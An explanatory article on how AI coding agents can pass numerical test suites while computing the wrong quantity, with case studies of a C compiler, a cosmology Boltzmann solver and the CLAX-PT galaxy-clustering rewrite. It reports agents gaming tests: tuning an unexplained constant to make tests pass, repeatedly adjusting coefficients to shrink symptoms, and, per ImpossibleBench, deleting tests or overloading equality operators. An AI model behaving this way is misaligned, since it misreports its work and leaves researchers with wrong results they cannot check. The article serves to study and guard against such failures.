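# How AI coding agents pass test suites while computing the wrong quantity

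## How a coding agent works against a test oracle

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and revises its code in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Programmers usually tell the agent what to build and give it a suite of tests, which are small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the output with an expected value. When every output matches, the suite is "passing" or "green", and the agent normally stops.

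Code that passes its tests can still compute the wrong quantity. It may return feet when the task called for metres, omit a factor of 2π, or contain a constant that the agent adjusted until the output matched the test data. Sometimes the whole calculation solves a different problem from the one posed. These errors are hardest to notice in scientific and numerical software, where a wrong number looks much like a right one. The program doesn't crash, and the researcher who asked for it often has no other way of knowing the answer.

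### The loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* sets out the mechanism for Codex, the company's coding agent. The model emits a tool call, which is a request to run a command or change a file. The surrounding software carries out the request and puts the output into the model's next input, and the model tries again with the new information. This goes on until the model emits no more tool calls and writes a message to the user instead. When the task comes with tests, the cycle usually runs like this:

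1. The agent reads the task, the existing code and whatever tests it has access to.
2. It writes or edits the program.
3. It runs the suite.
4. It reads the failures: which test failed, what value the test expected, what value the program returned.
5. It changes the program so as to remove the failures, and goes back to step 3.
6. When no failures remain, it reports that the work is complete.

A failing numerical test shows the agent the size and sign of the error. The agent can often use this information to find a mistake in a derivation, but it can also use it to fit a correction that cancels the error without fixing the mistake.

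Training reinforces the habit of working until the whole test suite passes. OpenAI (2025) says in a system card addendum that it trained codex-1, the model then behind Codex, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and that one aim was for the model to run tests repeatedly until they pass.

The model ends the loop, not the test suite, so an agent can give up with tests still failing or keep tidying code after they pass. People who leave agents running for days therefore wrap a second loop around the first. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) recommends the "Ralph loop", which sends the agent back to work whenever it claims to have finished and asks whether it really has. This helps with agents that stop too early, but does little when an agent has stopped at a wrong program that passes the tests.

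### Test oracles and the source of expected values

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formally defines it as a partial function from a sequence of test activities (inputs given to the program and responses observed) to true or false. The function is partial because the oracle has no verdict on some behaviour. The survey also describes the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, which nobody has outside trivial cases. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct output from incorrect output for a given input.

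Elaine Weyuker explained in 1982 that this problem is worse for programs that people write "to determine the answer in the first place" (quoted by Barr and colleagues) and would not need if they already knew the answer. She called such programs non-testable. Much scientific software fits this description, so its testers have to get their expected values from somewhere else.

One source is a reference implementation, an established program whose output serves as the expected value for the new one. Barr and colleagues discuss this under the name pseudo-oracle: a second version of the program, produced independently by another team or in another language, whose output must equal that of the first. Independence matters here. If an agent translates the reference program line by line, it will carry over the reference's mistakes, and agreement between the two then shows only that the translation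 is faithful. (For someone converting old Fortran code to a modern language, that may be all they want.)

Another source is an analytical result, a formula derived by hand. It doesn't depend on any earlier program, but for most problems of interest such formulas exist only for simplified cases, such as a perfect sphere or a limit in which a difficult term vanishes. Some analytical facts constrain the output without determining it. For example, Barr and colleagues note that the exponential function satisfies f(a) × f(−a) = 1, so a tester can check that the outputs at 0.3 and −0.3 multiply to 1 without knowing the correct value of either. Testers call a known relation between outputs on related inputs a metamorphic relation. This one would catch many faults, but a program that computes 10 to the power x or always returns 1 would also satisfy it.

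The agent can also write a test itself and fill in the expected value it believes to be right. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes how this fails if the agent has misread the specification. The agent derives both the code and the tests from the same misreading, so they agree with each other but not with what the user asked for.

The author of a test need not be the source of its expected values. An agent can write an entire test file but take every expected value from a reference implementation. Passing those tests is much stronger evidence that the code is correct than passing tests whose expected values the agent produced itself.

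### The set of programs that a suite accepts

Write a suite T as a list of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each with an expected value yᵢ and a tolerance εᵢ, the error that the test lets through. The suite accepts a program P if P comes close enough on every listed input, so the accepted programs form the set

A(T) = { P : |P(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i from 1 to n }.

The agent produces a series of programs P₀, P₁, P₂, … and, in the idealised loop, stops at the first one in A(T). A(T) contains every program that agrees with the oracle on the n test inputs to within tolerance, whatever it returns on untested inputs. If the expected values are right, this includes the intended program, but the stopping rule does not favour it over the others. Sion and April likewise observe that, for software in general, far more programs pass the visible tests than satisfy the specification, because the tests sample a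 small part of the input space.

This can happen even when the tests are correct. For example, the period of a pendulum making small swings is 2π√(L/g), where L is its length in metres and g is the strength of gravity. Suppose the suite's only test uses a one-metre pendulum on Earth, with g = 9.81. The expected period is 2.006 seconds, and all four programs below return it.

| What the program computes | L = 1, g = 9.81 | L = 4, g = 9.81 | L = 1, g = 1.62 (the Moon) |
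|---|---|---|---|
| 2π√(L/g), the correct formula | 2.006 | 4.012 | 4.937 |
| 2πL/√g, the wrong power of L | 2.006 | 8.024 | 4.937 |
| 2.006√L, gravity missing | 2.006 | 4.012 | 2.006 |
| 2.006, a bare constant | 2.006 | 2.006 | 2.006 |

Adding a test either shrinks A(T) or leaves it unchanged, depending on which inputs it uses. A test of a four-metre pendulum removes the second and fourth programs, but removing the third requires a test under different gravity, such as the Moon's. A hundred more tests of one-metre pendulums on Earth would remove none of the three wrong programs.

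The expected values in this example are exact, so the error does not come from the oracle. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) defines correctness separately for a program as a whole and for a program on a given test. An oracle is sound for a test if every program that passes is correct on that test. Even when an oracle is sound for every test in a suite, passing the suite does not show that the program is correct on other inputs. Staats and colleagues add that oracles are rarely sound in practice, since an oracle may check only some of a program's outputs and will miss any fault in the rest. A loose tolerance or a mistake in the reference implementation lets still more incorrect programs pass. Requiring exact equality does not solve the problem, because it rejects correct programs. Staats and colleagues give the example of an oracle with an expected value of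 1⅓ that rejects 1.3334 in an application where that accuracy would have been adequate.

Weyuker's criterion for judging test sets predates coding agents by decades but fits them rather well. As Barr and colleagues report it, a test set is adequate if the program inferred from it is equivalent to both the program under test and the specification. Inference here means deriving a program from input-output pairs, the reverse of testing, which looks for pairs that characterise a given program. An agent that revises code against failing tests is doing this kind of inference. The one-metre pendulum test fails the criterion because the agent could infer any of four programs from it. No one can apply the criterion mechanically to programs in general, because no general procedure decides whether two programs are equivalent.

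This does not show how often an agent ends up at a wrong member of A(T), because agents do not choose programs from the set at random. They have the task description and have been trained on many textbooks, so a current model would simply write down the pendulum formula. The one direct measurement in Sion and April is somewhat reassuring. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic, build three Python services five times each, and all 15 final programs passed tests hidden from the model. But the services were small and the specifications precise, and the researchers acknowledge that these conditions may have suppressed the failures they were looking for. Prior knowledge probably helps least when the quantity is unfamiliar or when textbooks disagree about its conventions. If the agent's first attempt to compute such a quantity correctly is a few per cent off and it starts adjusting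 the program, the test failures mostly determine what it changes.

### Tampering with tests and passing them honestly

An agent can also pass a test suite by interfering with the tests. Sion and April summarise results from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict their specifications, so any pass reveals a shortcut. The shortcuts range from deleting tests to operator overloading, in which the program redefines the equality operator so that a comparison returns true whatever the values are. In the notation above, the agent has replaced T with something weaker or disabled the comparison.

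In an honest pass, the agent changes neither T nor the comparison. It writes a program whose output agrees with the expected values when the original tests run as their writer intended. The program still computes the wrong quantity, because the tests did not determine the quantity. Precautions against tampering do not prevent this second kind of failure. Restoring the original test files undoes a deletion, and converting outputs to plain numbers before comparing them defeats an overloaded equality operator, but the program that returns 2πL/√g passes with or without these precautions.

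A program that memorises the test inputs and returns stored answers is on the border between honest and dishonest ways of passing. It leaves the test files untouched but doesn't attempt the calculation. A constant that an agent has tuned until the tests pass is a similar case, but just on the honest side, because the agent may present it, and the user may read it, as part of the theory.

### From a C compiler to a cosmology code

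An early template for leaving agents alone with an oracle for long stretches was a project to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine instructions. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, Carlini describes setting 16 instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write one. A short script started a new session whenever the last one ended. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler could build a bootable Linux kernel for three families of processor.

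Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests. He writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect", because the agent will solve whatever problem the verifier defines, even if it is the wrong one. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel, he used GCC, the established C compiler, as an oracle. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it broke, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, which narrowed the search and let each agent work on a different bug.

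The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but Carlini does not consider it a drop-in replacement for a real compiler. It fails to build some projects, and it uses GCC to compile the code for one early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Chris Lattner, who has spent much of his career on compilers, reviewed the code in Lattner (2026), *The Claude C Compiler*, and thought several design choices suggested that it was optimised to pass tests rather than to build general abstractions. Carlini warns that with autonomous systems it is easy to see tests pass and assume that the job is done, "when this is rarely the case".

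Nguyen (2026) adapted Carlini's method for a galaxy-clustering code called CLAX-PT. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen argues that testing against an oracle suffices for a compiler, because there is no physical theory behind the output that the program could get wrong while matching the numbers. The shortfalls Carlini lists show that "suffices" is too strong, but Nguyen is right that compilers differ from physics codes. Every existing C program is a further test of a compiler, and a miscompiled kernel often fails to boot. A physics code with a wrong dependence on one parameter still produces smooth, believable curves.

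Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, applied the method to physics in March 2026. He asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a Boltzmann solver, a program that tracks light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe and predicts the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. The new version had to be differentiable, meaning that it also computes how fast each prediction changes as a cosmological parameter changes. These rates let researchers fit parameters to data much faster. A single agent did the main work in sequence, because a small error early in the solver's calculation shifts everything after it.

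The oracle was CLASS, one of the two standard programs in the field. Mishra-Sharma told the agent to write unit tests with CLASS as the reference implementation and to run them continuously. He set the accuracy target at 0.1%, which is about how closely CLASS typically agrees with CAMB, the other standard program. After a few days the agent had reached what he calls sub-percent agreement across the various outputs. That is a looser claim than the target, since an error of 0.9% would satisfy it. The plot of accuracy over time comes from the agent, which reconstructed the figures at his request.

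Mishra-Sharma describes several weaknesses in the agent's work. For a while it tested the code only at the fiducial point, the set of input values scientists usually use to test such a code. It also made mistakes with gauge conventions. (A gauge is a choice of coordinates for describing small irregularities in the universe; intermediate quantities depend on the gauge, but observable predictions do not.) The agent spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once, and Mishra-Sharma, who works in a different field, was not in a position to spot them either. He writes that the resulting solver is not production-grade because it does not match CLASS acceptably in every regime.

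Testing at a single parameter point repeats the pendulum problem on a larger scale. One run of a Boltzmann solver yields thousands of numbers, so a comparison at the fiducial point looks thorough. It tests the shape of the predicted spectrum for one set of cosmological parameters, but not how the spectrum changes with, say, more dark matter. This gap is especially serious for a differentiable solver, which is built to compute how the output responds to parameter changes, because two functions can agree exactly at a point and have completely different slopes there. Mishra-Sharma's sample command for the Ralph loop asks the agent to keep working until it achieves 0.1% accuracy "across the entire parameter range", but a finite test suite can check this only at the points it includes.

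## What an agent fixed and failed to fix in a 57-session physics project

Nguyen adapted the C compiler method for the galaxy-clustering code CLAX-PT and documented which errors the agent corrected on its own and which it could not. The project took 12 work days and 57 sessions in spring 2026. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus models. It had to rewrite CLASS-PT, an established C program, in JAX, a Python library that can differentiate a whole program automatically. CLASS-PT also served as the test oracle.

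### What the program calculates

CLASS-PT predicts the galaxy power spectrum, P(k), which measures how strongly galaxies cluster at each length scale. Small values of the wavenumber k correspond to long distances and large values to short ones. A simple linear theory is accurate on the largest scales, but gravity has had more effect at shorter distances, so the program adds corrections. Physicists call the first round of these "one-loop". Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues (2020) describe how CLASS-PT computes them quickly in *Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS*. The program approximates the linear spectrum by a sum of power laws, for which the integrals in the corrections have exact solutions, and stores those solutions in matrices that do not depend on the cosmology. For each new set of cosmological parameters it mostly multiplies matrices, and a full run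 takes about 0.3 seconds.

One feature of the spectrum caused most of the trouble in the rewrite. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 150 megaparsecs apart (roughly 490 million light years), which appears in P(k) as a series of small wiggles. Cosmologists call them baryon acoustic oscillations, or BAO. Large-scale flows of matter have since blurred the preferred distance and flattened the wiggles. CLASS-PT therefore splits the linear spectrum into a smooth part, Pₛ, and a wiggly part, P_w, and damps only the wiggly part. At leading order, for matter, this gives

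P(k) = Pₛ(k) + exp(−k²Σ²) P_w(k),

where Σ grows with the typical distance that the flows have carried matter.

This formula applies to a map of true positions, which no survey has. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, and the galaxy's own motion towards or away from the observer changes the redshift. The resulting map is distorted along the line of sight but not across it, so the power spectrum depends on direction as well as on k. Cosmologists describe the direction by μ, the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, which is 0 across it and 1 along it. They usually summarise the dependence on μ in three weighted averages, called the monopole, the quadrupole and the hexadecapole.

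The same motions blur the wiggles more along the line of sight than across it. For maps of this kind, Chudaykin and colleagues replace Σ² with

Σ²ₜₒₜ(μ) = [1 + fμ²(2 + f)] Σ² + f²μ²(μ² − 1) δΣ²,

where f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows and δΣ² is another integral over the smooth spectrum. Across the line of sight this reduces to Σ², and along it to (1 + f)²Σ².

### The supervision rules

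The tests compared nine spectra with CLASS-PT's output at hundreds of wavenumbers. From the start, Nguyen also had the agent test at cosmologies other than the fiducial one, which the agent in Mishra-Sharma's project had failed to do for a while.

A new session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the sessions shared a log file, CHANGELOG.md. Carlini had told his agents to keep progress files for the same reason. Mishra-Sharma advises also recording failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. His sample entry describes an equation solver that could not handle the system and names its replacement. The log worked for ordinary bugs in CLAX-PT. For example, the agent fixed an error in the spacing of its sample points on the third day, and no later session went back to it.

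Another rule banned "fudge factors", numerical corrections that improve the match with the oracle but have no counterpart in the theory. Otherwise Nguyen stepped in only after several sessions without progress. The rules developed during the project, so the agent probably did not work under all of them from the first day.

### Fifteen documented issues

An appendix to the paper lists 15 events in which something went wrong or Nguyen had to intervene. Sorted by type, they look like this:

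| Type of issue | Events | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in copying an algorithm | 7 | Terms missing from the redshift-space matrices | The agent fixed all seven alone |
| Convention or unit | 3 | Confusion between row-by-row and column-by-column storage of a matrix | The agent fixed two alone and one after a hint |
| Numerical coefficient | 1 | Wrong coefficients in correction terms for the quadrupole and hexadecapole | The agent fixed it after a hint |
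| Test method | 1 | An unsuitable error measure where the hexadecapole crosses zero | The agent changed the measure |
| Tuned constant | 1 | A correction factor of 0.27 | The agent introduced it |
| Structure that does not fit the physics | 2 | Damping that ignored direction | The agent needed a physicist's intervention both times |

The spacing error is typical of the errors the agent handled well. To separate the wiggles from the smooth spectrum, CLASS-PT samples the spectrum at 65,536 points, breaks it into sine waves and removes components 120 to 240, where the wiggles show up. The points must be evenly spaced in k, because the wiggles repeat at nearly regular intervals in k. The agent had spaced its points logarithmically, which left the wiggles without a fixed period. Their signal therefore spread over many components, and the program removed the wrong part of the curve.

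A mistake in the hexadecapole was simpler. In linear theory the galaxy spectrum is proportional to (b₁ + fμ²)², where b₁ is the bias, which measures how much more strongly galaxies cluster than matter does. Only the f²μ⁴ term of the expanded square contributes to the hexadecapole, so (damping aside) b₁ should not appear there. The agent's version had extra factors of b₁. Chudaykin and colleagues use b₁ = 2 for a realistic galaxy sample, at which a single extra factor doubles the term. A test with a 1% tolerance would probably fail.

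In both cases the fault was in one place and the correct version was in the reference source code. An agent can print the intermediate results of both programs and look for the first one that differs, and Nguyen lists this kind of comparison among the tasks the agent excelled at. When the agent repairs the right line, the error drops sharply. It can do this without understanding why the correct formula works.

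The two fixes that needed a hint corrected results of the wrong overall size, one of them caused by a factor in a term called b₄. Tests that compared only the shapes of the curves missed the problem, and Nguyen spotted it from the magnitudes.

### Thirty-three sessions on six spectra

CLASS-PT has two routines for computing the multipoles, as the three averages are called. The faster one applies when the user switches off the damping of the wiggles. The one-loop terms are then simple polynomials in μ, so Chudaykin and colleagues could average over direction analytically and store the results. Each multipole then takes only two matrix multiplications.

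With damping switched on, μ also appears inside an exponential, so the shortcut fails. The program then computes the terms for each power of μ separately, damps the wiggly terms according to direction, and adds all the terms into a full spectrum P(k, μ). Finally, it averages the spectrum over direction numerically, using 40 values of μ.

The agent followed the wrong branch of the reference code, and its own program damped the wiggles equally in every direction. Six redshift-space spectra differed from those of CLASS-PT by 8% to 86%. The agent adjusted coefficients, ran the tests, saw some errors shrink and adjusted again. It spent 33 of the project's 57 sessions on this.

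No set of coefficients could have made the program correct. The table below shows the fraction of the wiggles that survives at leading order for f = 0.8, a plausible growth rate.

| k²Σ² | Left across the line of sight | Left along the line of sight | Along divided by across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 72% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 20% | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 4% | 0.11 |

The ratio in the last column changes with k, so a single coefficient that corrects the spectrum at one wavelength leaves it wrong at the others. The agent could change Σ instead, but this only moves the error from one direction to another.

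Giving each multipole its own value of Σ does not work either. In the leading-order formula, with f = 0.8 and the small δΣ² term left out, the wiggles in the matter hexadecapole change sign at k²Σ² of about 0.15. Direction-independent damping multiplies the wiggles by an exponential, which is positive for any Σ, so it cannot reproduce the sign change.

In the pendulum example too many programs passed the test, but here the agent was searching a family of programs with no member in A(T), the set that the suite accepts. The agent could not tell this from the test output, because some changes make the errors smaller whether or not the right coefficients exist. According to Nguyen, the agent treated reducing the symptom as fixing the cause.

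Comparing intermediate results, which had worked for the other bugs, was probably less useful here because it requires two programs that calculate the same things in the same order. CLASS-PT builds a full P(k, μ) before averaging, but a program organised around ready-made multipoles has no such array to compare.

The shared log did not help much either. Nguyen's abstract credits shared changelogs with having "surfaced stalled exploration across sessions", but according to the paper's discussion, the log stopped the agent from trying the same coefficient twice and could not show that none would work. The entries from these sessions record a series of reasonable attempts, with no repetition or contradiction. Nguyen estimates that a rule to call in a human after five to ten stalled sessions would have ended the episode around session 30 instead of session 56.

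Direction-independent damping was an understandable assumption. Chudaykin and colleagues considered it because it requires less computation, but found that it left non-negligible wiggles in the density and velocity spectra. They kept it for one class of galaxy integrals, where it changes the full spectrum by about 0.1% or less. An agent reading CLASS-PT would therefore find both direction-dependent and direction-independent damping in the same program.

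The damping may not account for all of the 8–86% error, though. It affects only the wiggles, a ripple of several per cent on a smooth curve. A fault there can produce a large relative error in a multipole close to zero, but it seems unlikely to do so everywhere. The appendix dates the redesign to 8 April and two further mistakes, in the galaxy quadrupole and hexadecapole, to 9 April. Mistakes like these, which the agent could fix once the program had the right structure, may have caused some of the error in the six spectra.

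### The hint and the redesign

Nguyen first asked the agent to reconsider the architecture, without mentioning any physics. The agent kept to the branch it had chosen. Nguyen then brought up anisotropic BAO damping, in which the blurring of the wiggles depends on direction. In a single session, the agent redesigned the module to assemble the full P(k, μ) and average it numerically by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a weighted sum of the function's values at a few well-chosen points. This method allows the damping to take a different value for each direction.

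Chudaykin and colleagues had published essentially this procedure in 2020. According to Nguyen, the agent had also finished mapping the CLASS-PT source code before the hint, so it had the relevant branch available. It evidently knew enough physics to act on the idea, since a hint of two or three words was sufficient. But in 33 sessions it had not asked whether the damping might depend on direction.

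Nguyen calls the missing ability "explanatory agency", which covers raising such questions unprompted and defending the answers. The paper compares the agent with a graduate student, who in Nguyen's view would eventually grow uncomfortable with an unexplained correction. That seems a fair description of this agent's behaviour, but the cause could be more mundane. The agent had a list of failing numbers and a log full of coefficient changes, which made another coefficient change an obvious next step. Common working rules also encourage such changes. Mishra-Sharma, for example, suggests telling an agent never to commit code that breaks passing tests. This is sensible advice for repairs but awkward for a redesign, which often breaks things before it improves them. There is no record of whether CLAX-PT had this rule.

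One physics concept was enough for the agent to abandon the wrong architecture, but the correct calculation took further help. The day after the redesign, the agent added the tuned constant of 0.27, which Nguyen rejected. The replacement put the direction-dependent formula for Σ²ₜₒₜ(μ) inside the new loop. Nguyen counts identifying this formula as an intervention separate from the redesign.

The finished module has about 2,100 lines and agrees with CLASS-PT to roughly 1% or better. Nguyen's final accuracy table uses reference spectra for a standard set of parameters from the Planck satellite's 2018 results, and the published benchmark data also cover variations on those parameters. Chudaykin and colleagues give 0.1% as the baseline accuracy of CLASS-PT, so a 1% disagreement is about ten times the error CLASS-PT aims for in solving its own equations. This is respectable for a first version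 and much better than an 86% error. Whether it is accurate enough depends on the survey data being analysed.

### Where the paper's claims and its record differ

Nguyen writes that the three problems the agent could not solve "all evaded oracle detection". The tuned constant did pass every oracle test, but the six spectra failed theirs for 33 sessions. The oracle detected the error in the spectra from the beginning but could not locate its cause.

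The two failures call for different remedies. While the six spectra were failing, nobody was likely to mistake the module for a finished one, so the failure mainly wasted time. More tests of the same kind would have produced more failures without explaining any of them. The tuned constant was more dangerous because it made the test suite pass while the program was wrong. The two errors that needed a hint got past the comparison that checked only curve shapes, yet Nguyen does not include them among the problems that evaded the oracle.

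The count of autonomous fixes also needs adjusting. Nguyen reports that the agent resolved ten of the 15 issues on its own, but the appendix table labels eleven rows "autonomous". The tally that accompanies the table reaches ten by listing the changed error measure separately. One of the remaining ten is the introduction of the tuned constant, which created a new fault. Without these two rows, the agent repaired nine faults in the code unaided. Nguyen acknowledges that the total of 15 is partly a matter of judgement and that a stricter count would give 13 or 14 events, partly because adding the constant and removing it 50 minutes later take up two rows.

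Nine out of 15 is still a good record, and the general pattern holds after the recount. But counting issues makes the agent look more self-sufficient than it was, because most of the sessions went into problems it could not solve by itself. The three events that involve the constant or the redesign took up far more sessions than the other 12 combined.

### Limits of the evidence

The development log records what changed in the code but not who proposed the change. Nguyen identified who proposed each change from memory, checked against the agent's review of its session logs. The session transcripts no longer existed by the time of the later audit, so nobody can review the conversations, and the cost of running the agent is unknown.

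A second pass classified the 15 events from the same log, without access to the original classification. Nguyen notes that this was not an independent check by another human. The two passes agreed on the type of every issue and on the level of human help in 12 cases. Two of the three disagreements were about whether the agent had needed a hint. The third was about the redesign. In one classification, it followed the failed request to reconsider the architecture and then the physics hint, while in the other it followed only the hint. The claim that a generic prompt did not work therefore rests largely on the supervisor's recollection.

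The project also had no controlled comparison. Nguyen did not try giving a stuck agent only the name of the right CLASS-PT function, which might have worked as well as the physics concept. Nguyen proposes a follow-up that would separately test three kinds of help on several stuck agents: a general request to rethink, a physics concept, and a pointer to the code. Until someone runs it, the case shows that a physics hint was enough to trigger the redesign, but not that it was necessary.

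Nguyen intervened only when the agent was stuck, so the record contains no cases in which the physicist's intuition was wrong or slower than the agent's own approach. Such cases may well occur, but the project was not set up to find them, and its record can't be used to estimate how often a supervisor's advice would have misdirected a productive agent.

Nguyen's broadest conclusion is that the trustworthiness of the output depended mainly on how the supervision was designed, not on how capable the model was. One project with one supervisor cannot separate these two factors, because no other model worked under the same rules and the same models did not repeat the task under different rules. A more capable model might have questioned the damping in its second session, or found a more elaborate set of coefficients to adjust.

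## Unit, dimensional and normalisation errors that curve-shape checks miss

Some errors in CLAX-PT changed the size of a result but hardly changed the shape of its graph. Errors of size come in three kinds, all of which the pendulum formula 2π√(L/g) can illustrate. The correct period for a one-metre pendulum on Earth is 2.006 seconds.

A dimensional error gives the result the wrong powers of length, time, mass or another base quantity. A program that computes a pendulum's period as 2πL/√g instead of 2π√(L/g) makes this error, because its output is in seconds times the square root of a metre, which isn't a time. A unit error leaves the dimension right but uses the wrong unit, as when the program returns 0.0334 for a one-metre pendulum, in minutes, and the user expects seconds. A normalisation error is a wrong dimensionless factor. Leaving out the 2π gives 0.319 seconds for the same pendulum,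 which is the correct period for one 2.5 centimetres long.

A unit error in an input can be harder to recognise, because the formula changes the size of the error. If a user enters a pendulum's length in feet while g stays in metres per second squared, the period comes out too long by a factor of √3.28, or about 1.81, which few people would recognise as the result of a unit conversion.

In numerical software, "shape" can also mean the layout of an array: its number of rows, columns and axes. An array-shape check on CLAX-PT would confirm that the program returns nine spectra with one value for each wavenumber, but nine rows of zeros would also pass. Such checks are still useful. Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Chain of Unit-Physics*, asked several language models for a program that calculates how long hot hydrogen takes to ignite. One model treated the enthalpy of the whole gas mixture, a single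 number, as a list with one entry per chemical species. As a result, the rate of temperature change was also a list, which an array-shape check would catch immediately.

A curve-shape check compares the form of two curves and ignores their overall size. This is useful when two programs follow different normalisation conventions or a detector records a signal in arbitrary units, because only the form can then be compared. But when the size is part of the answer, the check misses errors in it.

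### What a check cannot detect by construction

Suppose that multiplying every number in a program's output by three never changes whether the output passes a check. If the correct output passes, the tripled output passes too, so the check cannot detect an error that triples every value. The same is true of any other transformation that never changes the check's result.

The check would accept g(y*) at any tolerance and with any number of test points. Adding more checks with the same property doesn't help, but one check without it may be enough, such as comparing a single value in its proper units.

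Three common ways of comparing curve shapes have this property.

- Dividing each curve by its maximum. If c is a positive number, then cy/max(cy) = y/max(y), so the factor c disappears before the comparison begins.
- Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. Its formula is r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²], where x̄ and ȳ are averages. Replace y with ay + b, where a is positive. Subtracting the average removes b, and a cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction.
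- Comparing slopes on logarithmic axes. Since ln(cy) = ln c + ln y, multiplying by c moves the whole curve up or down and leaves every slope as it was.

The table compares these with an ordinary test of the relative error at each point, assuming a tight tolerance.

| Error in the output | Divided by maximum | Pearson correlation | Logarithmic slope | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value multiplied by a positive constant | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
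| A constant added to every value | Detected | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| An extra power of k | Detected | Sometimes missed | Detected | Detected |
| k in the wrong unit, where the curve is a pure power of k | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |

The last row follows from (ck)ⁿ = cⁿkⁿ, so mistakenly scaling k by c multiplies the curve's height by the constant cⁿ. A curve with bends or wiggles is a safer test because the same mistake moves those features to the wrong values of k.

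Correlation is a weak test even for errors that do change it. Over the range from 0 to 1, the correlation between x and x² is 0.97, so a test with a threshold of 0.95 would accept an area in place of a length.

Checks on totals can fail in a similar way when the program rescales its own output. In the ignition task, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B began with 1 part hydrogen, 0.5 parts oxygen and 3.76 parts nitrogen by number of molecules. Its code labelled these numbers "masses" and divided them by their sum to get mass fractions. A nitrogen molecule weighs 14 times as much as a hydrogen molecule, so hydrogen should make up 1.6% of this mixture by mass, but the code gave 19%.

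Sharma and Raman propose that experts write physical tests for agents to satisfy, and one of their examples requires the mass fractions to sum to 1. The faulty fractions pass this test because dividing any list by its sum gives a total of 1. They also pass another of the tests, which requires each fraction to lie between 0 and 1. The mistake did no harm here because the program also called a nonexistent function and so never ran.

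### Two factors of h in CLAX-PT

The size errors in CLAX-PT came from a convention in cosmology. To turn a galaxy's redshift into a distance, astronomers need the Hubble constant H₀, the present expansion rate of the universe. They disagreed about its value for decades, so they write it as 100h kilometres per second per megaparsec (Mpc) and quote distances in Mpc/h. A nearby galaxy's distance in Mpc/h is then the same number whatever the value of H₀. The Planck satellite's 2018 results give h ≈ 0.674.

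Programs often have to convert between plain megaparsecs and units that include h. The power spectrum P(k) has dimensions of volume, so its conversion involves h³.

| Quantity | From | To | Multiply the number by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Mpc | Mpc/h | h = 0.674 |
| Wavenumber k | 1/Mpc | h/Mpc | 1/h = 1.48 |
| Power spectrum P(k) | Mpc³ | (Mpc/h)³ | h³ = 0.306 |

According to Nguyen, the agent's code multiplied all the functions that handle galaxy bias by a spurious h³. At h = 0.674, this reduces their values to 0.306 of what they should be. If the factor applies to the whole spectrum, every point falls by 69%. The wiggles keep their positions and their height relative to the rest of the curve, so all three curve-shape comparisons give the same results as for the correct spectrum.

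Testing at several cosmologies does not expose the spurious factor if the comparison divides each curve by its maximum. The factor would be 0.306 at h = 0.674 and 0.389 at h = 0.73, but the division removes it in both cases. Comparing absolute values would reveal it at the first cosmology tested.

The other error affected only one term of a sum. The galaxy spectrum contains a correction with an adjustable coefficient, b₄, and Nguyen's appendix records the fix as a change from (k_h/h)² to k_h². Dividing by h² had made the term too large by 1/0.674², a factor of 2.20. Let s(k) be the share of the correct spectrum that comes from this term. The faulty spectrum divided by the correct one is then

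1 + (1/h² − 1) s(k) ≈ 1 + 1.20 s(k).

The total is 1.2% too high where the term supplies 1% of the spectrum, and 24% too high where it supplies 20%. Because the share varies with k, the error changes the shape of the curve, and a curve-shape check could in principle detect it if the term were large enough in the test. If b₄ is set to zero, the term vanishes and no comparison of the outputs can detect the error, whether it uses shapes or absolute values.

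A researcher who fitted the faulty code to survey data might not notice either error. On large scales the galaxy spectrum is roughly proportional to b₁², where the bias b₁ is a free parameter. To compensate for a factor of 0.306, the fit would raise b₁ by a factor of 1/√0.306, or 1.81, so a true bias of 2 would come out as 3.6. Redshift distortions limit this somewhat, because they depend on direction in a way that a larger b₁ does not reproduce. The b₄ error would be harder to detect, because the fit would return a b₄ that is 2.2 times too small and the predicted curve would be exactly right. Someone would find the mistake only by comparing the fitted b₄ with a published value or with a plausible range assumed beforehand.

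Nguyen does not define the "shape-based comparisons" that missed these errors. The main tests measured relative error, so a 69% deficit would have failed them. In the same passage, Nguyen writes that the oracle test produced a clear numerical discrepancy "in all these cases". Perhaps the shape comparisons were less formal, such as plots whose axes rescale automatically. Readers can start checking this at lines 274 and 275 of the project's public changelog, which the appendix cites for the two fixes.

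The main text also calls the b₄ error a "k-exponent" error, although k is squared both before and after the fix and only the power of h changes. The label matters because a wrong power of k would be a dimensional error and would tilt the curve, so a curve-shape check should have found it.

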